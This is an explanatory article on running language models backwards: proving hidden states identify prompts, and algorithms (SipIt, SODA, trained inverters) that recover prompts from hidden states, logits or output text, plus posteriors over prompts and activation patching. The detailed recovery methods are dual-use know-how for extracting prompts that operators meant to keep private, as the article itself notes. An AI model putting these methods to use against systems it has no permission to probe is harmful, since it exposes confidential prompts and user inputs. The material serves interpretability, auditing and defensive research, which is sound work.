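# Reverse simulation in language models: working back from outputs to inputs as a way of explaining them

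## What it means to run a language model backwards

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. It normally runs forwards, from a prompt to an output. Running it backwards means starting from an output, or from a state inside the model, and working out which input produced it or could have. Some people do this to recover prompts that others meant to keep private, and some to find inputs that set off harmful behaviour. It can also help explain what a model does. If a model has written something strange, an investigator may learn why by finding out what leads to that output.

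Such explanations are hard to find because nobody writes a language model's rules by hand. Developers train the model on large amounts of text, and in the process it acquires its own ways of solving problems. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), these strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word that a model such as Claude writes, and the developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside its models, long aimed for a full account of their mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards present-day safety work, including investigations into the root causes of unwanted behaviour. In these investigations, researchers often have to work out after the event which factors in the context caused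 a model's decision.

### The forward direction

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, using that vector and the ones at earlier positions. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one position is a hidden state, also called an activation.

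After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) write this step as E·h + b, where h is the final hidden state, E is a fixed matrix with one row per token, and b is a list of constants. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the only possible continuations are "Rome" with a logit of 2, "Italy" with 1 and "Paris" with 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

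A language model computes its logits from the input text by a fixed calculation. In this description, chance enters only when a token is sampled, so an output depends on both the input text and the random sampling. One can try to trace the output back to either.

### Three backward questions

"Reverse simulation" is not a settled term. In statistical physics, Takayanagi and Iba's *Backward Simulation of Stochastic Process Using a Time Reverse Monte Carlo Method* (2017) defines the related term "backward simulation" as random dynamics that trace a time-reversed path from a target region to the starting configuration. The paper shows that the naïve method does not work as expected and proposes a corrected one that uses importance sampling to weight the simulated paths. *Backward Simulation in Bayesian Networks* (2013) uses the same phrase for sampling that starts at the observed evidence and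 moves outward through a network of linked variables, weighting each trial. In research on explaining language models, "simulation" usually runs forwards, from input to output, and a person does it. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a person reads a model's explanation of one answer and infers what the model would answer to another input.

Work on running language models backwards goes by many names, and it is easier to sort by question than by method.

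Inversion means recovering the actual prompt a model was given, so a proposed answer is either right or wrong. An investigator who has the model's hidden states is in a strong position, because Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. Someone who sees only the model's outputs has less to work with. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) addresses this case and advises companies to restrict access to logits because of what they can reveal.

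Often, though, many inputs would do. The set of all inputs that lead to a given output or hidden state is its preimage. If the model always picked its top-scoring token, the preimage of "Rome" would contain every prompt for which "Rome" scores highest, and there are a great many of those. With random sampling the notion loses its edge altogether. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so any prompt at all could in principle produce any output. A bare list of possible causes is then useless, and one has to ask how probable each of them is. The answer is a posterior: the probability of each possible cause once the outcome is known. Bayes' rule gives it as

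P(prompt | output) = P(output | prompt) × P(prompt) / P(output).

The outcome can be a behaviour, such as using profanity, rather than one exact string. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) conditions on a behaviour by keeping only the responses that show it, in proportion to their original probability. If the starting distribution covers prompts as well as responses, the same calculation shows which prompts trigger the behaviour. The obvious way to collect examples is to run the model forwards and discard every response that doesn't show the behaviour, but this takes about 100,000 runs per example if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 responses.

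A counterfactual question is about what a particular output would have been if something had been different. Changing the prompt or the model and running it again is an intervention, which answers a different question. Ravfogel and colleagues take this distinction from Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning. Suppose the model wrote "Rome" when "Rome" had a probability of 0.67, and an edit to the model then lowers that probability to 0.60. A fresh run of the edited model might print "Italy", but so might a fresh run of the original. To learn what the edit would have done to the first "Rome", one has to keep the random draws the same, which means working back from the observed word to the draws that could have produced it. Many authors use "counterfactual" more loosely, for any edited prompt.

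### Two prompts and one output

The cause that best fits an output can be less probable than another cause. For example, an investigator might narrow the source of a suspicious output to two prompts. Users send prompt A nine times as often as prompt B. The model produces the output in one run out of ten from A and in eight out of ten from B.

| | Prior: share of requests | Probability of the output, given the prompt | Product | Posterior |
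| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Prompt B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

The products sum to 0.17, the overall probability of the output, and dividing each product by 0.17 gives the last column. B makes the output eight times as likely as A does, but A is slightly more likely to have produced it because A is so much more common. A is the more likely source only if its share of requests exceeds eight ninths. With equal shares, B's posterior would be 0.89.

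A search that looks only for the best fit returns B, and if it can choose any string of tokens, it tends to return something odder. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue in *BayesPrompt* that such searches produce "pseudoprompts", unintelligible strings that make a chosen answer very probable but that no person would write. The usual search minimises −log P(answer | question), which measures only fit. Adding −log P(question) brings the prior back in and penalises gibberish. A search for the single best prompt still reports only A and drops the 0.47 probability that belongs to B, so they sample from the posterior instead. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the question's text. It favours fluent wording, which is not quite the same as what users really type, and a different prior would shift the posterior.

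This calculation requires no knowledge of the model's internals. We get the probabilities 0.1 and 0.8 by running the model forwards on each prompt, and any other model with the same two probabilities would give the same posterior, however differently it computed them.

### Backpropagation and reverse engineering

Backpropagation, the central calculation in training, works back through a model's layers after a forward run. It uses the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each parameter (the adjustable numbers in the network) would affect the error. Training then changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error: new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. The backward pass doesn't produce any input text, so backpropagation is different from running a model backwards in the sense used here.

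Several prompt-search methods take the slopes with respect to the input tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient, one of the methods that Nando Tezoh and colleagues compare with their own, uses these slopes to shortlist replacements for a token. It then runs the model forwards on each candidate prompt and keeps the prompt with the lowest actual loss.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain models by their internal workings, is usually described as "reverse engineering". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability to Elhage and colleagues in 2021, who compared it to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code. "Reverse" here means working from a finished product back to its design, and most of the experiments still run the model forwards, from input to output.

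### What counts as a mechanism

Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use, two of which depend more on who did the research than on how they did it. The strictest technical meaning is the useful standard for judging backward methods. It requires an explanation to show, with causal evidence, which internal parts compute what and how this produces the output. Their example is the induction head. A model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" because some of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions, search for an earlier "A", while others attend to the token that followed it. This explains part of how the model gets from input to output. Some researchers want an explanation of the whole process, which would also have to include how the model detects the repeating pattern.

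The strict definition excludes methods that only compare inputs with outputs. Neither a recovered prompt nor a posterior over prompts is therefore a mechanistic explanation by itself, even if the posterior is perfectly accurate.

An explanation can name a model's internal parts and still be wrong about them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output, and tests that don't look inside the model can overstate it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju, 2026) examined the reasoning steps that a small model, Qwen3-4B, writes before its answers. Editing the text of a step and checking whether the answer changed to match suggested that 88.2% of the steps mattered. Intervening on the model's activations instead gave a figure of 76.9%.

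Internal tests of this kind usually rely on activation patching, which means replacing a hidden state or a component's output with one from another run and seeing how the model's output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces a chosen activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The choice of the other prompt determines what the test can detect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model stores the language of the prompt.

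Putting an activation from a "clean" run, where the behaviour occurs, into a "corrupted" run, where it does not, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a component needs two inputs at once, restoring only one has no effect, while breaking either one stops the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one changes nothing because the other takes over, so the reverse swap can miss an input that the model normally uses.

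Researchers often report the effect as a fraction, which *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also calls faithfulness:

(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

If the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the behaviour.

Patching is the common test because it changes the proposed cause directly, but most experiments patch only one place at a time. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether an effect measured this way still holds when something earlier in the network changes. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they predicted between two places showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they patched both together. This matters more in some cases than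 in others. In one well-studied set of heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size.

A single hidden state also mixes many kinds of information. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent each hidden state with a few active features out of a large set, and to rebuild the state from those features. They can then read or edit one feature instead of the whole vector.

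A successful edit does not establish how the unedited model works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses this point and describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues in which a patch combines two components of a hidden state. The first tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, and the second can change the output but is normally inactive. The patch passes a signal from the first to the second, so the answer changes by a route that the model was not using before.

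Backward methods face a similar risk with text. A search can find a prompt that reproduces an output exactly, but through a mechanism unrelated to the one that originally produced it. Every such method should therefore be judged on whether its backward step reveals the original mechanism or only finds an input that gives the same output.

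## Recovering the exact prompt from hidden states

An investigator can have a model's hidden states without the prompt that produced them. Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked cache of a server's intermediate results and an interface that exposes them. They proved that the states identify the prompt and built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers it token by token. Because SipIt returns the true input, the investigator doesn't have to worry that a search has found a different input that happens to fit, but still has to work out how much the true input explains.

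### Why different prompts give different states

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. A language model could be injective on prompts even though many of its parts lose information. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries, so two vectors that differ only by a constant added to every entry give the same output. But these parts accept any vector, whereas a prompt is one of a finite number of token sequences, and a space with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for each prompt to have a different hidden state.

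The theorem concerns r(s; θ), the final-layer hidden state at the last token of a prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum prompt length and a decoder-only transformer, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The initial parameters must come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The model's components must also be smooth in a particular sense. Then, with probability one,

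s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all pairs of prompts at once. The other assumptions are trivial in practice: hidden states with at least four entries, and at least one attention head per layer.

The proof has three steps. The first shows that the hidden state is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. Polynomials, exponentials and the softmax are real-analytic, and adding, multiplying or composing such functions, or dividing by one that is never zero, gives another real-analytic function. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that all of these functions are real-analytic.

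The second step shows that collisions occur at almost no parameter settings. For two different prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final states, which is zero when they collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Suppose a model has one parameter, and one prompt's state is θ² while the other's is θ + 2. They collide only when θ is 2 or −1, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting either value. Collisions can be common if the states aren't analytic functions of θ. For example, if the states were max(0, θ) and 0, they would collide for every negative θ.

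To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different final states. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, setting the parameters of every layer to zero makes each layer pass its input on unchanged. The final state is then the vector for the last token plus the vector for its position, and these vectors can be chosen so that the two final states differ. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, one attention head can be set up so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first place where they differ and copies in information about the token there. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, and the union of finitely many sets with zero volume also has zero volume.

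The third step shows that training does not undo this. It would do so if a gradient-descent step squashed a whole region of parameters into the collision set, as rounding can. In the one-parameter example, rounding θ to the nearest whole number would send everything between 1.5 and 2.5 to the collision at 2. The Jacobian determinant of the step measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume around each point. It is real-analytic too, and when all parameters are zero it equals

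(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d,

where η is the step size, d is the length of a hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training target. This is positive, so the determinant can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, a step can bend and stretch a region of parameters but cannot flatten it. After any finite number of steps the parameters still have a density, and the probability of a collision is still zero. The argument also covers training on batches of examples, however someone chooses them.

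### Exceptions and rounding

Someone who sets the parameters by hand can break injectivity. If they give two tokens the same embedding vector, prompts that differ only by swapping one for the other produce the same hidden states. They can also make two position vectors equal and tune the remaining weights to suppress other information about order.

A more practical limitation is that computers round real numbers. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the proof doesn't cover common training practices such as clipping gradients and updating parameters in low precision. Rounding also makes some collisions unavoidable for long prompts. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 17 bits per token, so there are more 3,900-token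 prompts than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. But nearly all of these prompts are random strings of tokens, so the count doesn't show that any two sensible prompts collide.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions directly. They compared the last-token states of every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion comparisons, using text from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed collection called The Pile. They counted distances below about 10⁻⁶ as collisions and found none in any model or layer. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. The closest pairs they inspected were near-duplicates, usually code snippets that differed only in a few line breaks at the end.

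In a second test, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. That number fits Gemma 3 1B, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs for each prompt, but GPT-2 Small, the other model they tested, has a smaller vocabulary and would give about 13 billion in total. The test covers only prompts that differ in their last token, and no feasible test could cover more than a tiny fraction of all prompts.

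The effect of coarser rounding depends on whether it is applied to the weights or the hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits and still found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves, using 100,000 texts and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families. This produced no collisions at 8 bits and a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model that can still compute precise states, whereas rounding the states can make nearby ones identical.

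### How SipIt recovers a prompt

SipIt relies on the fact that the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the unknown prompt is "a b". The investigator has the model and one layer's hidden states at both positions.

1. The state at position 1 depends only on the first token. SipIt runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" in turn until the result matches the observed state. The match is "a".
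2. With "a" in place, SipIt tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares the state at position 2. The match is "a b", and the prompt is complete.

Recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × |V| checks, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, that is about a million checks, whereas there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

SipIt usually needs far fewer checks because it tries likely tokens first. It starts with a vector in place of the unknown token and uses the gradient of the mismatch between predicted and observed states to move the vector so that the mismatch shrinks. It then tries the untested token whose embedding is closest to the vector. If that token fails, it updates the vector and tries again. A poor guess slows the search but can't lead to a wrong answer, because SipIt accepts a token only when running the model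 forwards reproduces the observed state.

Recovery can be exact even if the states are slightly noisy. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at a given position. If the error in the observed state is less than Δ/2, it is still closer to the true token's state than to any other candidate's, so recovery remains exact. Nobody knows Δ in advance, so Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a strict tolerance and relaxing it only if no token matches.

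The main test used 100 prompts, of which 90 were meaningful text and 10 were random tokens. The baselines were a brute-force version of the method that tries tokens in random order, and an adaptation of HardPrompts, a gradient-based prompt search originally built for models that combine images and text.

| Model | Prompts | Method | Tokens recovered | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 100 of 20 tokens | SipIt | 100% | 28 s |
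| GPT-2 Small | 100 of 20 tokens | Brute force | 100% | 3,890 s |
| GPT-2 Small | 100 of 20 tokens | HardPrompts | 0% | 6,133 s |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 of 10 tokens | SipIt | 100% | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 of 10 tokens | SipIt | 100% | 549 s |

On the two larger models, SipIt tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each prompt token, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama. It also recovered all 150 of the 100-token prompts from GPT-2's hidden states. A third of these prompts were random tokens, and SipIt inverted them faster than real text, so it doesn't depend on the prompt being predictable.

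All these results require the hidden state at every position. The theorem is stronger, implying that the last state alone identifies the whole prompt. But with only the last state, the step-by-step procedure fails because it cannot check the first token before guessing the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. Someone who has only the output text or the logits cannot use SipIt.

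### Searching in continuous space

SipIt checks an actual token after every update of its vector. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) instead let the vector move freely for up to 2,000 steps, usually matching no token, and only then looked for tokens near it. They tested the nearest candidates by running the model forwards and accepted the first that reproduced the observed state. If none did, they took the nearest token anyway.

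On 10-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, Słowikowski and Majewski's method recovered 66.9% without any error when given 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% when given 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They attribute the improvement to the larger set of candidates, because the correct token was usually near the top of the list even when the search chose the wrong one. However, the number of steps also doubled. When they ran SipIt on 100 of these prompts, it recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 96% at 30.6 seconds per token for the more accurate version of their own method.

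The search most often failed to recover "the", "and", "of" and the comma, even though these would be the easiest tokens to guess from context. Very frequent tokens have embeddings that lie close together, so a small error in the vector is enough to pick the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits have embeddings that lie further apart, and they were easier to recover. In some cases the free vector reproduced the hidden state closely but was nearest to the wrong token. This can happen when the search is allowed to use vectors that don't match any token and so couldn't appear in a real prompt.

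An investigator can check a recovered prompt without seeing the original by running the model forwards on it and comparing the resulting hidden states with the observed ones. When every token was correct, the total mismatch stayed around 10⁻¹¹. A wrong token made it jump, and the error carried over to later positions, so by the end of the prompt the mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for incorrect recoveries than for correct ones.

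### Three meanings of "invertible"

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be invertible. In the strict mathematical sense, every possible output vector must correspond to exactly one input, which is not true of language models. In a weaker sense, each prompt in a finite set must have its own hidden state, which is true of practically all language models. In the practical sense, someone must be able to find and run a procedure that recovers the prompt from its hidden state. Badger sets the limit at about 24 hours of computation on an H100, a chip common in AI data centres.

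In practice, the exact prompt usually can't be recovered from the last token's hidden state alone. Badger froze several language models and trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the input from that one vector. With 16-token inputs, decoders recovered about 35% of the tokens from small Llama and Qwen models. With 512 tokens, this fell to 5–6%. A decoder trained on a model with random parameters recovered 4.7%, so next-token training had made the input only slightly easier to recover.

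Badger concludes that these states contain relatively little information about the input. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about whether any difference between prompts survives, however small or tangled, while the decoders show how much a network can extract with limited training. A low score could just mean that the decoder is weak, so Badger includes a control. A decoder trained in the same way recovered 33.5% of 512 tokens from a network that had learned to reproduce its own input, compared with 5.0% from a network of the same size and type that had learned to predict the next token. Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually takes only a few of the earlier ones, and the model can look back at those directly. Training therefore does little to make the model keep the whole input in an accessible form at the last position.

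### Information present and information used

SipIt recovers the right prompt but doesn't explain the mechanism, because comparing hidden states works the same way whatever the model's attention heads and features are doing. Investigators trying to explain a model's behaviour usually have the prompt already.

Nikolaou and colleagues make the larger claim that injectivity gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses". Probing means training a small model, called a probe, to predict some property of the prompt from a hidden state. The theorem does help to interpret a probe that fails. At least in exact arithmetic, the property can't be missing from the state, so it must be hard to extract.

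Injectivity makes successful probes harder to interpret. If every prompt has its own state, the state determines every property of the prompt, including whether it contains an even number of e's. A flexible enough probe could in principle recover any such property, even one the model never uses. The theorem also holds at initialisation, when the parameters are random, so injectivity isn't evidence about what a model has learned to do.

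An experiment by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that a hidden state can contain information about the prompt that doesn't affect the model's top prediction. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the same ending to each, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was "dog" every time, but the last-token states were all clearly distinct. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two were 6.2 apart in the final layer. Each state therefore identifies which of the 10,000 passages came first, yet replacing any of these final states with any other would leave "dog" as the model's top choice. The passage may still affect the probabilities of less likely tokens, or what the model writes later. Finding out requires intervening on the states and seeing what changes, because knowing that the states differ doesn't establish what effect the differences have.

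The claim about causal analyses has a related problem. Causal abstraction is one way to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses a map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables, changes a variable in both, and checks whether the outputs still agree. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, which makes the test worthless. Injectivity helps explain this result, because a state that preserves the entire prompt contains everything needed to run the algorithm from scratch. A powerful map can therefore run the algorithm itself, and the researcher then credits the network with the computation. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps, on the assumption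 that models store each variable in a simple linear form. The test needs some such assumption about how the model encodes information, and the injectivity theorem doesn't provide one.

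## Recovering the prompt from the output alone

After an incident, an investigator is more likely to have the output text, and perhaps some of the logits, than the hidden states that SipIt requires. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats hidden states as the richest source of information about an input, followed by logits and then generated text. It also notes that many interfaces to leading models expose the top 20 logits, so outsiders often have more than the text.

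### When a match identifies the prompt

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars and colleagues turn inversion into a search for the input x′ that minimises a distance

Φ(f(x′), y),

where f is the target model and y is the observed output. They want the distance to be zero for the true prompt and above zero for every other prompt, so that a search that reaches zero has found the right one. Whether the second condition holds depends on what y contains.

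If y is only text, and the model always picks its top-scoring token, they use

Φ_text = Σᵢ [maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)].

The distance is the sum, over all output tokens, of the probability of the model's top choice minus the probability of the token that actually appeared. It is zero whenever every observed token is the top choice, which can be true for many prompts. TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, outputs "You should be ashamed of yourself" for both "Did Brad Pitt die 2022?" and the gibberish "or decre grossziewic". Both prompts have a distance of zero, so the distance can't be used to determine which one produced the output.

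If y includes the logits, the distance compares those instead. Suppose the observed logits for "Rome", "Italy" and "Paris" are 2, 1 and 0, and a candidate prompt gives 3, 1 and 0. "Rome" has the highest logit in both cases, so the text distance is zero, but the logit distance is not. By the injectivity theorem, different prompts almost surely have different final hidden states h. The logits are E·h + b, so different hidden states give different logits as long as the columns of E are linearly independent. Rounding aside, a candidate that reproduces all the logits is therefore the original prompt.

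The text distance is also less reliable when tokens are sampled, as they usually are in deployed chatbots. Even the true prompt can then have a distance above zero, because some of the observed tokens weren't the top choice. Skapars and colleagues leave sampling to future work. For some purposes, any prompt that produces the text is enough. *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation* (Denamganaï and Subr, 2026) also uses gradients, but to find prompts that yield a desired text, whether or not anyone used them.

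### How SODA searches

A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. SipIt avoids searching them all by recovering one token at a time, but the output logits depend on all the prompt tokens together. SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), an algorithm by Skapars and colleagues, therefore adjusts every position at once. It requires access to the model's weights, and the auditor has to choose the input length in advance.

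A model normally receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. SODA also allows blends, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". For each position, it keeps a list z of adjustable scores, one per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The model then receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. The weights vary smoothly, so the search can follow a gradient. All scores start at zero, so every token starts with the same weight.

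Each step of the search works as follows.

1. SODA runs the model on the current blend and measures the distance between its logits and the observed ones.
2. It backpropagates to find g, the gradient of that distance with respect to the scores.
3. It updates the scores with a version of Adam, a standard optimiser. With the settings for TinyStories-33M, the update is

   m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
   v ← 0.995v + 0.005g²
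   z ← 0.9 × [z − 0.065 × m / (√v + ε)],

   where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. It takes the top-scoring token at each position, runs the model on those real tokens, and stops if the distance is practically zero.

In the update, m is a running average that smooths the direction of the search, and v reduces the step for scores with large gradients. The factor of 0.9 in front of the bracket is the decay, which shrinks every score by 10% per step, so a token keeps its lead only while the gradient keeps raising its score.

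Every 50 steps, SODA resets m and v to zero, which erases the direction it was moving in. Both averages then start too low. Standard Adam corrects for this, but SODA doesn't. Because v builds up more slowly than m, the steps after a reset are unusually large. The first is 0.1/√0.005, or about 1.4, times its corrected size, and if the gradient stayed constant, the steps would grow to about three times their corrected size within a dozen steps. A reset can push the search out of a dead end. If it doesn't, SODA replaces all the scores with small random numbers every 1,500 steps and starts again.

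A vector can fit well without matching any real token, a problem Słowikowski and Majewski also ran into. The check in step 4 deals with this by making sure SODA accepts only actual token sequences. It also saves time, since a blend's top-scoring tokens may be right long before the blend settles fully on one token per position.

Skapars and colleagues removed these components to see which ones mattered. The full algorithm recovered 79.5% of their test inputs. This fell to 44.2% without resets, 45.5% with the usual Adam correction, and 20.0% without decay. The blended inputs contributed little by themselves. Without the other three components, they recovered 23.4%, about the same as a plain search over embedding vectors (24.6%).

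### Recovery by length and type of input

The 79.5% comes from 10,000 strings of random tokens, 1,000 for each length from one to ten. SODA could use all the logits for one output token of TinyStories-33M and run for up to 100,000 steps per input. Every string it accepted as a match was correct. On the same test, greedy coordinate gradient, which changes one token at a time, recovered 11.8%, and the best of the other existing methods recovered 19.7%.

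The share of inputs recovered falls steeply as they get longer. SODA found every two-token input within 1,000 steps and about 90% of the four-token inputs. At ten tokens it found only 13.6%, even with 100,000 steps, and almost none when the target was Qwen-2.5-3B. However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to invert. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, was about as easy to invert as the much smaller GPT-2 Small, and easier than a Qwen model a third of its size.

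SODA fails in these cases because it doesn't reach the right input in the time allowed, not because the logits lack the information to identify it. If many ten-token inputs shared the same logits, SODA would sometimes have returned a wrong one, and it never did. The middle tokens are the bottleneck because they are harder to recover than the first and last. Skapars and colleagues suspect that the last token is easier because the logits retain the most information about it, but they have no explanation for why the first is easier.

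Ordinary text was easier to recover than random strings. SODA recovered 87.6% of inputs taken from Reddit and 95.7% of those from the children's stories that the model was trained on. Adding a penalty for improbable wording, much like the prior in *BayesPrompt*, raised recovery to 98.1% for stories but lowered it to 75.3% for random strings. When full logits are available, the match alone determines the answer, so a prior can only help the search find it. If the true prompt is itself improbable, the penalty pulls the search away from it. With 100 starting points in parallel, SODA also recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens, but Skapars and colleagues give only examples, without a success rate.

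### How much of the output is necessary

To measure how much each kind of information helps, Skapars and colleagues ran SODA for 1,000 steps on inputs of one to three tokens. They varied the number of output tokens from 1 to 100, and the number of logits per output token from none to the whole vocabulary. At every output length, SODA recovered fewer than 17% of the inputs from text alone and more than 94% with full logits.

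They also counted how many of the inputs that SODA accepted were wrong:

| Information for each output token | 1 output token | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 98.2% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 48.8% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Text and top logit | 78.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Text and top two logits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So many prompts can produce the same single word of output that almost every match is a wrong prompt. At fifty words, very few prompts fit, and SODA accepted no wrong inputs. It still missed most of the right ones, so the remaining problem at that length is the search. One likely reason is that the text distance gives the search little guidance. Once an observed token becomes the top choice, its term drops to zero and provides no further information about how to improve the candidate input, whereas the logit distance keeps shrinking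 until the match is exact.

Counting the possible values also gives a reason to expect the jump from one logit to two. A 32-bit number has at most 4.3 billion values, and there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ three-token inputs, so many inputs must share a top logit. Two logits allow far more combinations. The result won't carry over to long prompts, because identifying one of all possible 20-token inputs takes about 312 bits, and two 32-bit numbers have only 64. The top 20 logits would have 640 bits, which could be enough to identify the prompt but wouldn't make it easier to find.

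### Inverters trained on examples

SODA starts a new search for every output. The alternative is to train a second model, an inverter, on many pairs of prompts and outputs so that it can propose a prompt directly. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, first posted in November 2023) was the first paper to do this with a language model's next-token probabilities.

They first checked whether the model's probabilities retain information about distant words. In 100 Wikipedia texts, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared the model's predictions further on. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions p and q, Σ p log(p/q), fell towards zero as the distance from the swap grew. This measure weights each difference by the token's probability, so it mostly reflects the likely tokens. They also wrote the probabilities out at 16-bit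 precision and counted the bits that differed. Many bits still differed far from the swap, so the probabilities retained some information about the original word, largely in tokens that the model would almost never produce.

Their inverter is based on T5, a model with 222 million parameters that turns one text into another. The target, Llama 2 7B, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prediction is a list of 32,000 log-probabilities. They cut the list into 42 pieces, converted each piece into a vector that T5 can take as input, and trained T5 on about 2.3 million prompts to write out the prompt behind each list. The inverter recovered 26.6% of new prompts exactly from the base model and 23.4% from the chat version. Another inverter, trained on the chat model's text instead of its log-probabilities, recovered none exactly but often got much of the wording right.

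One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The inverter mistakenly reconstructed a question with the same structure about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, and supplied the correct publication year for the wrong book. Morris and colleagues found that the target model's probabilities favoured neither title.

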